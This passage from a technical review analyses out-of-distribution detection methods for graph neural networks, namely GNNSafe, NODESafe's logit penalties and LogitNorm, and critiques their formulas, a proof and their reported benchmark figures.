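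Twitch users also tend to have many neighbours. The dataset sizes that Xu and colleagues list imply an average of about 32 neighbours in the German Twitch graph and about four in Cora. Suppose again that a node and all but one of its neighbours score 2, and the threshold is 5. The remaining neighbour must score at least 26 to change the classification of a node with four neighbours, and at least 194 for a node with 32. One extreme score is much more likely to change a node's classification in Cora, although it can still do so for Twitch users with few neighbours.

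Yang and colleagues also infer the root cause from which of their penalties works better when used alone. This comparison doesn't establish the cause, because a penalty could improve detection for other reasons, such as changing what the network learns.

### How to measure the damage

Researchers could check this most directly by keeping one trained network fixed and comparing which nodes are flagged as OOD before and after propagation. For each set of scores, they could use the threshold that accepts 95% of ID nodes, then count the nodes that go from right to wrong and from wrong to right. AUROC shows only the net result, so it could rise even if propagation caused many new mistakes.

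They could then trace each new mistake to its source. If $s_i$ is node $i$'s negative energy score before one round of propagation and $s_i'$ is its score afterwards, then

$$s_i' - s_i = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{1-\alpha}{d_i}\,(s_j - s_i),$$

so every neighbour has an exact share in the change. If extreme scores are to blame, one or two neighbours should account for most of the change at many of the newly misjudged nodes. Those nodes should also tend to have few neighbours. If many neighbours contribute similar amounts, the problem is more likely to be a general error in the scores or the way the graph connects the two groups. Graphs without cross edges, such as those in the Twitch and structure-manipulation tests, would rule out the second possibility.

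Another check is to replace each initial score with its rank among all nodes and then propagate the ranks. This doesn't change the AUROC before propagation, so any difference afterwards must come from the size of the scores. A much higher AUROC with ranks would be strong evidence that extreme values harm detection. A lower one would mean that the size of the scores is useful information, as it apparently was when Wang and colleagues added up label energies. Capping the scores or using medians would be a less drastic test of the same idea.

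To explain the harmful scores that these checks identify, researchers could split each one into its mean logit and its KL term. If logit shift is the direct cause, harmful nodes should have unusual mean logits, high for OOD nodes and low for ID nodes. If high-scoring OOD nodes have ordinary mean logits but large KL terms, the network is too confident about them, and correcting logit shift would not solve the problem.

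## Does penalising uneven logits during training work?

Yang and colleagues' method, NODESafe, adds two penalties to the training loss of a graph network. The version that also trains with OOD exposure is called NODESafe++. Detection improved in all but one of their comparisons with GNNSafe, but the reason is less clear. The formula for one penalty is flawed, and the proof that the penalties bound the score contains an error. Yang and colleagues also report no results without propagation, so their experiments don't show whether the penalties make averaging safer or simply produce a better classifier.

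### How the two penalties work

The first penalty acts on the logit norm, the length of a node's vector of logits. If $M$ is the mean norm over the nodes, the penalty is the variance of the norms divided by $M$:

$$L_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|z_v\| - M)^2\big].$$

The second penalty does the same for $S_v$, the sum of node $v$'s logits, which has mean $\bar S$:

$$L_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{\bar S}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(S_v - \bar S)^2\big].$$

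The sum is the number of classes times the mean logit, so this penalty directly penalises logit shift. By default, Yang and colleagues add $0.999\,L_{\text{norm}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{sum}}$ to the usual loss. With OOD exposure, they compute the sum penalty separately for ID and OOD nodes, but the norm penalty for all training nodes together.

Suppose three nodes have the logits from the earlier table on shift and scale.

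| Logits | Norm | Sum | Negative energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1) | 4.24 | 6 | 4.10 |
| (9, 6, 6) | 12.37 | 21 | 9.10 |
| (12, 3, 3) | 12.73 | 18 | 12.00 |

The norms have a mean of 9.78 and a variance of 15.35, so the norm penalty is 1.57. The sums have a mean of 15 and a variance of 42, so the sum penalty is 2.8. After weighting, the norm penalty adds about 1.57 to the loss and the sum penalty only 0.003.

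A training step on the norm penalty, taken directly on the logits, multiplies all of a node's logits by the same factor, which is above one if the node's norm is below average and below one otherwise. This changes the confidence but keeps the predicted class. A step on the sum penalty adds the same constant to all of a node's logits, which doesn't change the predicted class or the confidence.

Training treats the two means in the denominators as constants, so the gradient does not push the network to raise $M$ just to shrink the fraction. But the norm penalty does not limit $M$ either, because it is zero whenever all norms are equal, whether the common norm is 10 or 1,000.

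The two penalties overlap, because the norm includes the mean logit $\bar z$:

$$\|z\|^2 = C\,\bar z^2 + \|z - \bar z\mathbf{1}\|^2.$$

For (9, 6, 6), the first term is 147 and the second is 6, so nearly all of the length comes from the mean logit. The norm penalty discourages a large shift in either direction because it makes the norm large.

However, the norm does not indicate the direction of a shift. Subtracting 4 from each of the logits (4, 1, 1) gives (0, −3, −3), which has the same norm. The norm penalty is therefore the same for both nodes, even though the negative energy score falls from 4.095 to 0.095. The logits sum to 6 and −6, so the sum penalty can separate the two nodes.

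The norm penalty could even create logit shift. Suppose an ambiguous node has logits (1, 0.5, 0), whose norm of 1.12 is far below the mean of 9.78. Multiplying its logits by 8.7 would raise the norm to the mean, but would also raise the top probability from 0.51 to 0.99. If cross-entropy keeps the probabilities unchanged, the network can reach the target norm only by adding 5.13 to every logit or subtracting 6.13 from every logit. The score would then be 6.81 or −4.45, instead of 1.68. The sum penalty discourages such shifts, which is a good reason to use the two penalties together.

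### What happens when the mean sum is near zero or negative

Dividing by the mean is safe for norms, which are never negative. A sum of logits can have either sign, so its mean can be close to zero, which makes the sum penalty very large. With a variance of 4, the penalty is 40 when the mean is 0.1 and 4,000 when it is 0.001.

If the mean sum is negative, the penalty is negative too, and training lowers the loss by making the sums less equal. With a mean of −0.1, a variance of 4 gives a penalty of −40, and a variance of 400 gives −4,000. Cross-entropy does not prevent this, because adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes the sum but not the cross-entropy.

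The mean sum is often near zero. As explained earlier, gradient descent with weight decay shrinks the final layer's mean weight vector towards zero, and the mean logit tends to shrink with it. At the start of training, the weights are random and centred on zero, so a negative mean sum is about as likely as a positive one.

Yang and colleagues analyse the gradient and conclude that the penalty pulls each node's sum towards the mean, but this is true only when the mean is positive. Their formula has no absolute value or other safeguard, though their released code may add one. Dividing by a fixed positive number or by the mean norm would avoid the problem.

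### Do equal norms bound the score?

According to Proposition 3.3 of the NODESafe paper, if all logit vectors have norm $M$, the negative energy score always lies between $\log C - M/\sqrt{C}$ and $\log C + M/\sqrt{C}$. The lower bound is correct because the score equals the mean logit plus $\log C$ plus a KL term that is never negative, by the identity derived earlier, and a vector of norm $M$ cannot have a mean below $-M/\sqrt{C}$.

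The upper bound is wrong. With seven classes, as in Cora, and a norm of 10, it gives 5.73, but the logits (10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) have the same norm and a score of 10.00. The bound therefore fails for nodes that the classifier confidently assigns to one class, which is the result that training is meant to produce.

The error is in the last step of the proof. Yang and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers, a method for finding where a function can reach a maximum under a constraint. The method requires $e^{z_c}/z_c$ to be the same for every class, from which they conclude that all the logits must be equal. But for positive $z$, $e^z/z$ falls until $z = 1$ and then rises, so a large logit and a small one can give the same value. For example, one logit just below 10 and six of about 0.0005 satisfy the condition and give a much higher score than equal logits. Equal logits are not even a local maximum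 once $M$ exceeds $\sqrt{C}$, which is about 2.65 for seven classes.

A correct upper bound is easy to find. No logit can exceed the norm, and the log-sum-exp is at most $\log C$ above the largest logit, so

$$\log C - \frac{M}{\sqrt{C}} \;\le\; -E(z) \;\le\; M + \log C.$$

Equal norms therefore bound the score, but the proposition's bound is too tight. With seven classes and a norm of 10, scores can range from −1.83 to about 10.00, a span of 11.8, compared with 7.6 under the proposition.

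If every node's logits also sum to zero, the scores can span only 5.9, half the range that equal norms alone allow. The highest possible score is 9.26, when one class has a high logit and the other six are equal. The lowest is 3.33, when the classifier rules out one class and rates the other six equally likely.

These bounds apply only to nodes whose norm is $M$. Without OOD exposure, the penalties cover only ID nodes, so the loss does not stop an OOD node from having a norm of 30 and a score of 30. Training might still lead the network to produce similar norms for OOD nodes, but the proposition does not guarantee it.

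### Results against GNNSafe

Yang and colleagues used the same test settings and the same two-layer graph convolutional network as Wu and colleagues, and applied propagation in every case. The results below are percentages for training without OOD exposure.

| Test | AUROC, GNNSafe | AUROC, NODESafe | FPR95, GNNSafe | FPR95, NODESafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, structure | 87.52 | 94.07 | 73.15 | 25.63 |
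| Cora, features | 93.44 | 95.30 | 38.92 | 23.08 |
| Cora, left-out labels | 92.80 | 93.80 | 30.83 | 29.41 |
| Twitch, Spanish | 49.07 | 94.44 | 93.98 | 25.84 |
| Twitch, French | 63.49 | 96.12 | 90.80 | 24.93 |
| Twitch, Russian | 87.90 | 79.40 | 43.95 | 90.24 |
| ogbn-Arxiv | 71.06 | 72.44 | 87.01 | 84.27 |

Yang and colleagues also tested two more citation networks, Citeseer (3,327 papers in six classes) and PubMed (19,717 biomedical papers in three). With structure manipulation, the mean FPR95 over the three citation networks fell from 64.2% to 35.8%, which is the 28.4-point improvement they report in their abstract. The mean fell by 18.0 points with feature interpolation, but by only 6.7 points with left-out labels.

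On Twitch, the mean AUROC rose from 66.82% to 89.99%, but the results differed by region. Detection went from poor or useless to good on the Spanish and French graphs. On the Russian graph, where GNNSafe already worked well, AUROC fell by 8.5 points and FPR95 rose from 44% to about 90%, so a detector set to keep 95% of German users would also accept about 90% of Russian users. Anyone choosing between the two methods for a new region would not know in advance whether detection would improve or get worse.

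OOD exposure removed the problem. NODESafe++ reached an AUROC of 99.75% on the Russian graph, compared with 98.10% for GNNSafe++, and cut the mean FPR95 on Twitch from 33.57% to 3.43%.

The penalties made little difference on ogbn-Arxiv, where the OOD papers are newer than the ID papers. AUROC rose by 1.2 to 1.5 points for each of the three years. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because ID and OOD papers have similar mean scores, and because a classifier that gets only about half of the fields right produces muddled logits. The first reason is persuasive, because making scores more even within each group does not help much when the groups have nearly the same mean.

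The penalties did not generally reduce classification accuracy. It rose from 64.90% to 69.90% on Citeseer with structure manipulation and from 70.40% to 71.79% on Twitch, but fell from 53.39% to 51.20% on ogbn-Arxiv. The penalties add almost nothing to the training time. They also raised AUROC on Cora with four other network types, including one that does not use the edges.

In tests on Twitch, adding the penalties from the start of training, when the logits are still close to random, harmed both classification and detection. They worked better when added once the network could classify reasonably well. The best weight for the sum penalty was about 0.001, and weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 gave better results than GNNSafe.

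### What each penalty contributes

Yang and colleagues also trained networks with only one of the penalties. The table compares these networks with GNNSafe and GNNSafe++, which use neither. All values are AUROC in per cent, and the Cora values are means over the three settings.

| Test | Neither | Sum penalty only | Norm penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.25 | 69.25 | 92.57 | 94.39 |
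| Twitch | 66.82 | 65.42 | 86.23 | 89.99 |
| ogbn-Arxiv | 71.06 | 61.54 | 71.86 | 72.44 |
| Cora, with exposure | 92.98 | 81.86 | 93.16 | 95.36 |
| Twitch, with exposure | 95.36 | 81.51 | 96.23 | 98.50 |
| ogbn-Arxiv, with exposure | 74.77 | 63.02 | 73.17 | 75.49 |

The sum penalty alone made detection worse in all six rows, though Yang and colleagues write that it "does not significantly improve" detection. The largest drop was 22 points on Cora, where the result fell below the 83.09% that plain energy achieves without propagation.

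If uneven logit sums directly caused the extreme scores, a penalty that evened them out should have helped at least a little. Yang and colleagues suggest that the penalty could not control the shift while the scores were unbounded. That would explain why the penalty didn't help, but not why the results were worse than GNNSafe's.

The flaw in the formula offers a better explanation. If the mean sum is negative, training would drive the sums apart and add the shifts that the penalty should remove. When the sum penalty is used alone, no norm penalty limits the sums. If all the norms equal $M$, no sum can exceed $M\sqrt{C}$ in absolute value.

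The size of the effect fits this explanation too. At the default weight of 0.001, a sum penalty of ordinary size would hardly change training, but one with a mean sum near zero in its denominator could dominate it. Yang and colleagues do not state the weight they used when testing the sum penalty alone, so an unusually large weight could also explain the effect. Recording $\bar S$ during a single training run would distinguish the two explanations.

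The norm penalty alone improved on GNNSafe in all three tests without exposure, which is why Yang and colleagues call the lack of bounds the root cause. But the penalty also discourages large logit shifts, so the improvement could come from smaller shifts, more even confidence, or both.

The results with exposure also fit poorly with the idea that bounds matter most. The norm penalty alone raised AUROC by only 0.2 points on Cora and 0.9 on Twitch, and lowered it by 1.6 on ogbn-Arxiv. Adding the sum penalty then raised it by 2.2 to 2.3 points in each test. Most of NODESafe++'s AUROC advantage over GNNSafe++ therefore appeared only when both penalties were present.

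This pattern suggests that the penalties depend on each other. The norm penalty limits how large the sums can grow, and the sum penalty stops the network from meeting the norm target by shifting logits. Measuring how much the mean logits vary between nodes, before and after adding each penalty, would test this directly, but Yang and colleagues publish no such measurements. Their ablation does not show how much logit shift ordinary graph networks have, or whether it does any harm.

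### Do the penalties make averaging safer?

According to Yang and colleagues, the penalties help because fewer nodes have extreme scores to pass on to their neighbours. If so, the penalties should improve detection much more with propagation than without it. This can't be checked on any of the datasets because there are no results for the penalties without propagation. On Cora with structure manipulation, ordinary training gives an AUROC of 71.73% before propagation and 87.52% after it, and NODESafe gives 94.07% after it.

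NODESafe's AUROC before propagation is missing. If it were about 72%, the penalties would help only by improving the averages, as the diagnosis predicts. If it were 85%, the individual scores would already be much better before averaging, and the spread of errors could explain only part of the improvement.

Results on the Spanish Twitch graph suggest that the penalties improve individual scores. Plain energy ranks most pairs there in the wrong order, and a few extreme nodes cannot cause that, as explained earlier. To reach 94.44%, the penalties must have changed the scores of a large share of users.

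Differences in node degree may explain how. A graph convolutional layer can give well-connected nodes larger logits, as shown earlier, and Wu and colleagues note that the Twitch graphs differ in edge density and degree distribution. A whole region could therefore score too high because its users have more followers in common, rather than because they resemble the training data. Training the network to give nodes of every degree the same logit norm would remove much of this effect. It would also remove a useful signal where the effect happened to help detection, as it may have on the Russian graph. Comparing norms and scores by degree in each region would test this explanation.

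Shorter training may also explain some of the gain. Both methods train for 200 epochs and keep the network from the epoch with the lowest classification loss on validation data. With the penalties, this epoch came much earlier: 61 instead of 148 on Cora, 87 instead of 156 on Twitch, and 111 instead of 145 on ogbn-Arxiv. Yang and colleagues present this as faster convergence. But logits tend to grow as training continues, so a network from epoch 61 may have smaller and more even logits just because it trained for less time. Testing GNNSafe at the same early epochs would show how much of the gain comes from the penalties.

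*What Information Matters?* proposes a different cause for the failures on Cora with structure manipulation. The OOD papers in that setting have ordinary features and unusual edges, so a network that relies mostly on the features can be confident about them. *What Information Matters?* therefore trains separate networks on the features and the edges, to keep signals that come from only one of them out of the main network. If this explanation is right, the penalties could help by changing what the network learns from its inputs, even if the spread of extreme scores was not the main problem.

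### Errors and gaps in the published figures

Yang and colleagues did not rerun the competing methods to measure detection, and state that they took the results for GNNSafe and most other baselines from Wu and colleagues. The GNNSafe figures for Cora, Twitch and ogbn-Arxiv match that source. Reusing published results is common, but NODESafe ran with different software versions and had more settings to tune. The search covered five values for each of two weights, and Yang and colleagues do not say which data they used to choose the values. If they used OOD test nodes, the comparison would favour NODESafe.

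It is unclear where the baseline figures for Citeseer and PubMed come from, and six of the nine citation-network comparisons rely on them. Yang and colleagues cite a paper by Wu and colleagues, but that paper tested neither dataset. Its appendix covers Cora, Amazon-Photo and Coauthor-CS. There are no NODESafe results for Amazon-Photo or Coauthor-CS, where GNNSafe's AUROC was already above 97%, which left little room for improvement.

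Some of the PubMed entries are almost certainly copies of the Cora entries. In the structure setting, GNNSafe has an AUROC of 87.52% and an accuracy of 75.80% on both datasets, and GNNSafe++ has 90.62% and 76.10% on both. The accuracies in the feature setting also match, at 76.40% and 76.80%. Two datasets with different papers, features and numbers of classes would not produce six identical values by chance.

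The FPR95 values for PubMed differ from those for Cora, so this mistake does not directly affect the 28.4-point average. Without PubMed, the average would be 32.2 points. On Cora alone, where the baseline is traceable, FPR95 fell by 47.5 points.

The results for PubMed's left-out-label setting also look odd. Nine of the fourteen methods reach exactly 100.00% accuracy, although the same kind of network gets only about 75% when all three classes are present. Removing one class makes the task easier, but so many perfect scores suggest that something may be wrong with the split.

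A comparison of training speed contains a more misleading error. The "AUROC" values it lists for GNNSafe++ (81.88% on Cora, 65.58% on Citeseer and 72.78% on PubMed) are the values that the other results give for AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve. This makes NODESafe++ seem 21 points better than GNNSafe++ on Citeseer and 12.8 points better on Cora, when the actual differences in AUROC are 4.5 and 4.0 points.

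One smaller inconsistency is that NODESafe's FPR95 on Citeseer with feature interpolation is 42.47% in one place and 45.47% in another. Another is that Yang and colleagues report a mean FPR95 improvement of 5.8 points with exposure and left-out labels, but their results average 7.2. Neither changes which method performs better.

A bigger problem is that NODESafe's results are single values, with no standard deviation across runs. The 23-point gain on Twitch is probably too large to be due to chance, but the gains of 1.4 points on ogbn-Arxiv and 1.0 on Cora's left-out labels could easily be, as could the smaller differences between using one penalty and two.

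### Tests by other researchers

An independent evaluation gave much less consistent results. In *Text Meets Topology*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) assembled eleven networks whose nodes carry text, such as papers, products and social-media users. They created OOD nodes by rewiring edges, swapping text between nodes, leaving out classes, splitting papers by date, and rewriting text with synonyms, antonyms and typing errors. Some swaps use text from another node of the same class, so the mismatch between a node's text and its place in the network is subtle.

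In one set of results, NODESafe's AUROC ranged from 38.06% to 89.81%, with wide margins around many of the values. The lowest value is worse than guessing, so a penalty that makes scores more even does not ensure that it ranks them correctly.

This range does not show whether the penalties helped or hurt, since GNNSafe may have performed just as poorly on the same networks. The tests also use different data and kinds of shift from the original ones, so they do not check NODESafe's results on Cora or Twitch. Wang and colleagues used the tests to introduce a competing detector, so they had less reason to tune NODESafe carefully.

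Later papers can seem to confirm baseline results that they only copied. Xu and colleagues report the same AUROC of 90.62% for GNNSafe++ on Cora with structure manipulation, but they too took it from Wu and colleagues. They call GNNSafe++ the strongest baseline, although NODESafe++ has higher published AUROCs in all three Cora settings. Their own method reaches 94.32% for structure, 97.60% for features and 94.11% for left-out labels, compared with 94.64%, 96.56% and 94.88% for NODESafe++. These differences are small and do not come from a shared set of runs, so they cannot establish which method is better.

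## Does normalising logits during training work?

LogitNorm removes the length of the logits from the training loss, whereas NODESafe's norm penalty pushes all lengths towards a common value. Normalising greatly improved detection on small images. On graphs, it raised AUROC modestly in most tests, but it often made FPR95 worse and seriously harmed detection on Twitch. It also leaves the usual energy score unbounded, because detectors compute it from the raw logits, which can still have any length.

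### How LogitNorm works

*Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) starts from the problem described earlier, that cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the logit vector gets longer, even after the network has classified an example correctly. In the paper's plots, the average logit norm keeps growing during training, both for CIFAR-10 images and for images of house numbers that the network never trains on. Both then tend to get a softmax confidence close to one.

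Their remedy is to divide the logits by their norm before the softmax:

$$L_{\text{LN}}(z, y) = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\|z\|)}}{\sum_{c} e^{z_c/(\tau\|z\|)}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a fixed temperature. The vector that enters the softmax always has length $1/\tau$, so the network can lower the loss only by changing the direction of its logits.

The temperature has to be small. With $\tau = 1$ and ten classes, the probability of the true class cannot exceed about 0.24, and the loss cannot fall below about 1.42. Wei and colleagues prove a looser lower bound of 0.80 on the loss and draw the same conclusion. They use 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which gives the normalised logits a length of 25. They choose the value by training several networks and testing each on images of random noise, which they say takes a lot of computation.

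### What the loss controls

The logits from the earlier table show how the two losses differ. Suppose the photograph shows a cat, which is the first class, and $\tau$ is 0.2.

| Logits | Cross-entropy loss | LogitNorm loss |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1) | 0.095 | 0.057 |
| (12, 3, 3) | 0.00025 | 0.057 |
| (9, 6, 6) | 0.095 | 0.467 |
| (2, −1, −1) | 0.095 | 0.004 |

Tripling the logits lowers the cross-entropy but does not change the LogitNorm loss. Adding 5 to each logit leaves the cross-entropy unchanged but raises the LogitNorm loss, because the shift makes the vector longer, and dividing by a larger norm shrinks the gaps between classes. The last row has the same gaps as the first but a mean of zero, so none of its length comes from a shift shared by all the logits.

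LogitNorm therefore discourages logit shift, at least for examples that the network classifies correctly. The effect is weak at the recommended temperature of $\tau = 0.04$, though. The loss for (9, 6, 6) is already below 0.005, even though the mean logit accounts for 96% of that vector's squared length, so removing the shift would hardly lower the loss.

The effect reverses for examples that the network gets wrong. If the photograph shows a chicken, the LogitNorm loss at $\tau = 0.2$ is 3.59 for (4, 1, 1) but only 1.68 for (9, 6, 6), which adds 5 to each logit. Under cross-entropy, a network can make a prediction less confident by shrinking all its logits. LogitNorm prevents this because the normalised vector always has the same length, so the network can instead lower its confidence by adding the same amount to every logit.

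With two classes, a network with normalised logits can express a mild preference only by shifting both logits up or down together. To give one class a probability of 0.7, the logits must differ by about 0.85, but the normalised vector must have length 25. The only solutions are about (18.1, 17.2) and (−17.2, −18.1), where the shift accounts for almost all of the length. Both pairs give the same probabilities, yet their negative energy scores are 18.5 and −16.9. A network with many classes has more freedom, because it can express uncertainty by giving two classes similar high logits and all the others low ones.

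### Raw and normalised logits at test time

Wei and colleagues normalise the logits only in the loss. At test time, their detectors use the raw logits, whose norms are very informative. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD set, ordinary training produced mean norms of 12.80 for ID images and 10.91 for OOD images. After LogitNorm, the means were 1.48 and 0.49, so ID logits were on average about three times as long as OOD logits.

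Nothing in the loss directly makes logit norms smaller for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. A training step taken directly on the logits moves them at right angles to their current direction, so a small step hardly changes their length. Multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by a common factor leaves the loss unchanged, so weight decay can shrink that layer without raising the loss. This probably explains why all the norms are small, but not why OOD norms are so much smaller. Wei and colleagues leave a rigorous account to future work.

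They also tried adding a multiple of the logit norm to the cross-entropy loss. This shrank the logit norms for both groups, to means of 1.90 and 1.74, but detection was worse than with ordinary training. Mean FPR95 rose from 49.52% to 57.62%, and AUROC fell from 91.55% to 73.27%. This experiment doesn't test NODESafe's penalty, which evens out norms instead of shrinking them, but it does show that controlling the norm can remove a useful signal along with the extreme values.

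The same conflict arises when the detector itself normalises the logits. Energy computed from normalised logits is bounded. For seven classes and a logit vector of length 25, the negative energy score lies between −7.5 and 25.0, which is still wide enough for one neighbour to change a node's classification. The score also loses the information in the raw norm. Energy computed from the raw logits keeps this information but has no bound.

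Cosine classifiers offer a much tighter bound. They compute each logit from the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and a class's weight vector. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so an energy computed directly from them would give scores within 1 of $\log C$. Generalized ODIN, a cosine-based detector that uses the largest cosine as its score, had a mean FPR95 of 25.24% in Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, compared with 15.65% for LogitNorm with softmax confidence. The two methods differ in other ways, but the tighter bound brought no obvious advantage when each image was scored separately.

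### Results on images

Wei and colleagues trained a WideResNet five times with each loss and tested it on the same six OOD sets that Liu and colleagues used. The values below are percentages averaged over the six sets.

| Training data and score | FPR95, cross-entropy | FPR95, LogitNorm | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 49.52 | 15.65 | 91.55 | 96.91 |
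| CIFAR-10, energy | 26.82 | 19.14 | 93.07 | 96.09 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 79.82 | 58.35 | 75.10 | 85.75 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 70.87 | 65.46 | 81.45 | 84.84 |

Both scores improved, but softmax confidence gained much more and overtook energy. Short logits help to explain this, because softmax confidence rises clearly with their length, whereas long logits push it close to one for nearly every image and hide differences in length. In one pair of images, ordinary training gave both the ID and the OOD image a confidence of 1.0, while LogitNorm gave them 0.66 and 0.14.

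Accuracy hardly changed in these tests (94.75% against 94.69% on CIFAR-10). The raw confidences were far too low for such an accurate classifier, but a single temperature chosen after training corrected them.

The energy results depend on the temperature, which matters for graphs. Wei and colleagues used 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100, instead of the temperature of 1 that Liu and colleagues had recommended. For example, two images could each have ten logits that average zero, with nine equal and lower than the tenth, and have the reported average norms of 1.48 and 0.49. Their negative energy scores would be 2.47 and 2.32 at temperature 1, and 1.40 and 0.47 at temperature 0.1. Adding 0.2 to all the logits of the second image would reverse the order at temperature 1 but not at 0.1. When logit norms are small, energy at temperature 1 is therefore very sensitive to any remaining logit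 shift.

### Extended Logit Normalization

Later tests on a wider set of images were less favourable. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared LogitNorm with ordinary training on the OpenOOD benchmark and proposed a replacement, ELogitNorm. The results below are AUROC percentages, with softmax confidence as the score.

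| Test | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.03 | 92.33 | 92.89 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.73 | 96.74 | 96.68 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.27 | 78.47 | 79.68 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.76 | 81.53 | 84.51 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 83.34 | 82.66 | 83.06 |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 90.13 | 93.04 | 93.58 |
| ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | 76.02 | 74.62 | 76.88 |
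| ImageNet-1K, far-OOD | 85.23 | 91.54 | 93.19 |

LogitNorm improved far-OOD detection on all four collections but near-OOD detection only on CIFAR-10. It also lowered classification accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points after the shorter training schedule and by up to 1.4 points after 200 epochs.

Ding and colleagues trace these weaknesses to what they call feature collapse. They found that LogitNorm concentrates the feature vectors in a few directions, with almost no variation in the others. That would hurt detectors that rely on the features, and LogitNorm did work poorly with ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before computing a score.

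Ding and colleagues' measurement is more convincing than their explanation. They argue that the logit norm is roughly proportional to the length of the feature vector, so dividing the logits by their norm draws features towards the origin. Their proof relies on a lower bound that fails when a network has more features than classes, as their networks do, because a feature vector can then be at right angles to every class's weight vector and contribute nothing to the logits, however long it is. The LogitNorm loss also does not depend on the length of the logit vector, so it does not reward shorter logits.

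ELogitNorm replaces the norm with the average distance from the feature vector to the decision boundaries. If $m$ is the predicted class and $w_c$ the weight vector of class $c$, the logits are divided by

$$D = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \neq m} \frac{z_m - z_c}{\|w_m - w_c\|}.$$

Each term is the distance to the boundary where classes $m$ and $c$ have equal logits. If all the weight vectors are 10 apart, both distances for (4, 1, 1) are 0.3, and dividing by 0.3 turns the gap of 3 into 10. For (12, 3, 3), $D$ is 0.9 and the gap after division is again 10. The distance between the weight vectors thus sets the scale of the normalised logits in place of $\tau$, so the method has no temperature to tune.

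The logits (9, 6, 6) also give a gap of 10, because $D$ depends only on differences between logits. Unlike LogitNorm, ELogitNorm therefore doesn't discourage logit shift, and it leaves the level of the energy score as unconstrained as cross-entropy does. This is harmless for softmax confidence, but it makes the method poorly suited to graphs if logit shift causes the extreme scores there.

ELogitNorm did better than LogitNorm in seven of the eight rows above, and its accuracy after 200 epochs was close to or better than that of ordinary training. The comparison with cross-entropy on ImageNet-1K may favour ELogitNorm, because Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the ELogitNorm network for another 30 epochs, while the cross-entropy figures match those OpenOOD published for its own networks.

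They also say that ELogitNorm consistently improves other detectors on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, but their detailed results contradict this. Near-OOD AUROC fell for all six detectors they tested on CIFAR-100 and for four of the six on ImageNet-200. ReAct and SCALE are the most relevant here because both adjust the features and then usually compute an energy score. On CIFAR-10, ELogitNorm raised SCALE's far-OOD AUROC from 86.46% to 96.94%. On ImageNet-200, it lowered near-OOD AUROC from 84.84% to 80.84% for SCALE and from 81.87% to 78.56% for ReAct.

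Neither form of normalisation solved the problem of images that belong to known classes but look different from the training images. When Ding and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images to the ImageNet-200 ID set, near-OOD AUROC was 54.35% with cross-entropy, 51.92% with LogitNorm and 52.29% with ELogitNorm. Far-OOD AUROC still improved, from 66.11% with cross-entropy to 72.42% with LogitNorm and 73.62% with ELogitNorm.

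### Results on graphs

As a comparison for NODESafe, Yang and colleagues trained GNNSafe's graph convolutional network with the LogitNorm loss and then propagated the energies as usual. The table gives the results, in per cent, for six of the eleven tests without OOD exposure, with GNNSafe's result first in each pair.

| Test | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, structure | 87.52 → 88.33 | 73.15 → 61.04 | 75.80 → 80.00 |
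| Cora, features | 93.44 → 93.26 | 38.92 → 38.44 | 76.40 → 80.80 |
| Cora, left-out labels | 92.80 → 93.50 | 30.83 → 34.99 | 88.92 → 89.24 |
| PubMed, structure | 87.52 → 89.31 | 44.64 → 75.10 | 75.80 → 74.90 |
| Twitch | 66.82 → 57.50 | 76.24 → 94.12 | 70.40 → 67.10 |
| ogbn-Arxiv | 71.06 → 71.50 | 87.01 → 85.93 | 53.39 → 46.34 |

Across the eleven tests, AUROC rose in eight, but FPR95 got worse in seven. Both happened in all three Citeseer settings. With feature interpolation, for example, AUROC rose from 83.46% to 88.11% while FPR95 rose from 68.83% to 72.35%. This can happen when most ID nodes score further above the OOD nodes but a small group of ID nodes gets very low scores. LogitNorm could produce such a group because it lets some ID nodes have much shorter logit vectors than others.

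The 30-point rise in FPR95 on PubMed is the most striking result but one of the least reliable, because GNNSafe's PubMed figures are in doubt. The comparisons on Cora, Twitch and ogbn-Arxiv, which use figures from Wu and colleagues, are stronger evidence.

On Twitch, LogitNorm raised AUROC from 49.07% to 60.87% on the Spanish graph but lowered it from 63.49% to 52.15% on the French graph and from 87.90% to 59.49% on the Russian one. Detection with LogitNorm was poor on all three graphs, whereas NODESafe worked well on the Spanish and French ones.

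With OOD exposure, LogitNorm no longer hurt results on Twitch, where GNNSafe++ had an AUROC of 95.36% without LogitNorm and 95.33% with it. On ogbn-Arxiv, LogitNorm still lowered AUROC, from 74.77% to 72.21%, and accuracy again dropped by about seven points.

### Why did it work less well on graphs?

Yang and colleagues say that LogitNorm helps less than NODESafe because the norms of the raw logits still vary a lot. LogitNorm allows this variation because its loss does not depend on the raw norm. In a graph convolutional network, well-connected nodes can have logits with larger norms, and LogitNorm does not penalise this.

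Their evidence for the variation is indirect. They trained a graph attention network, a different type from the one in their main tests, and added a layer with two outputs before the final layer so that they could plot the nodes. The plot shows the lengths of the vectors formed by these two outputs. These vectors are not the logits from which the detector computes energy, because Cora has seven classes and therefore seven logits per node.

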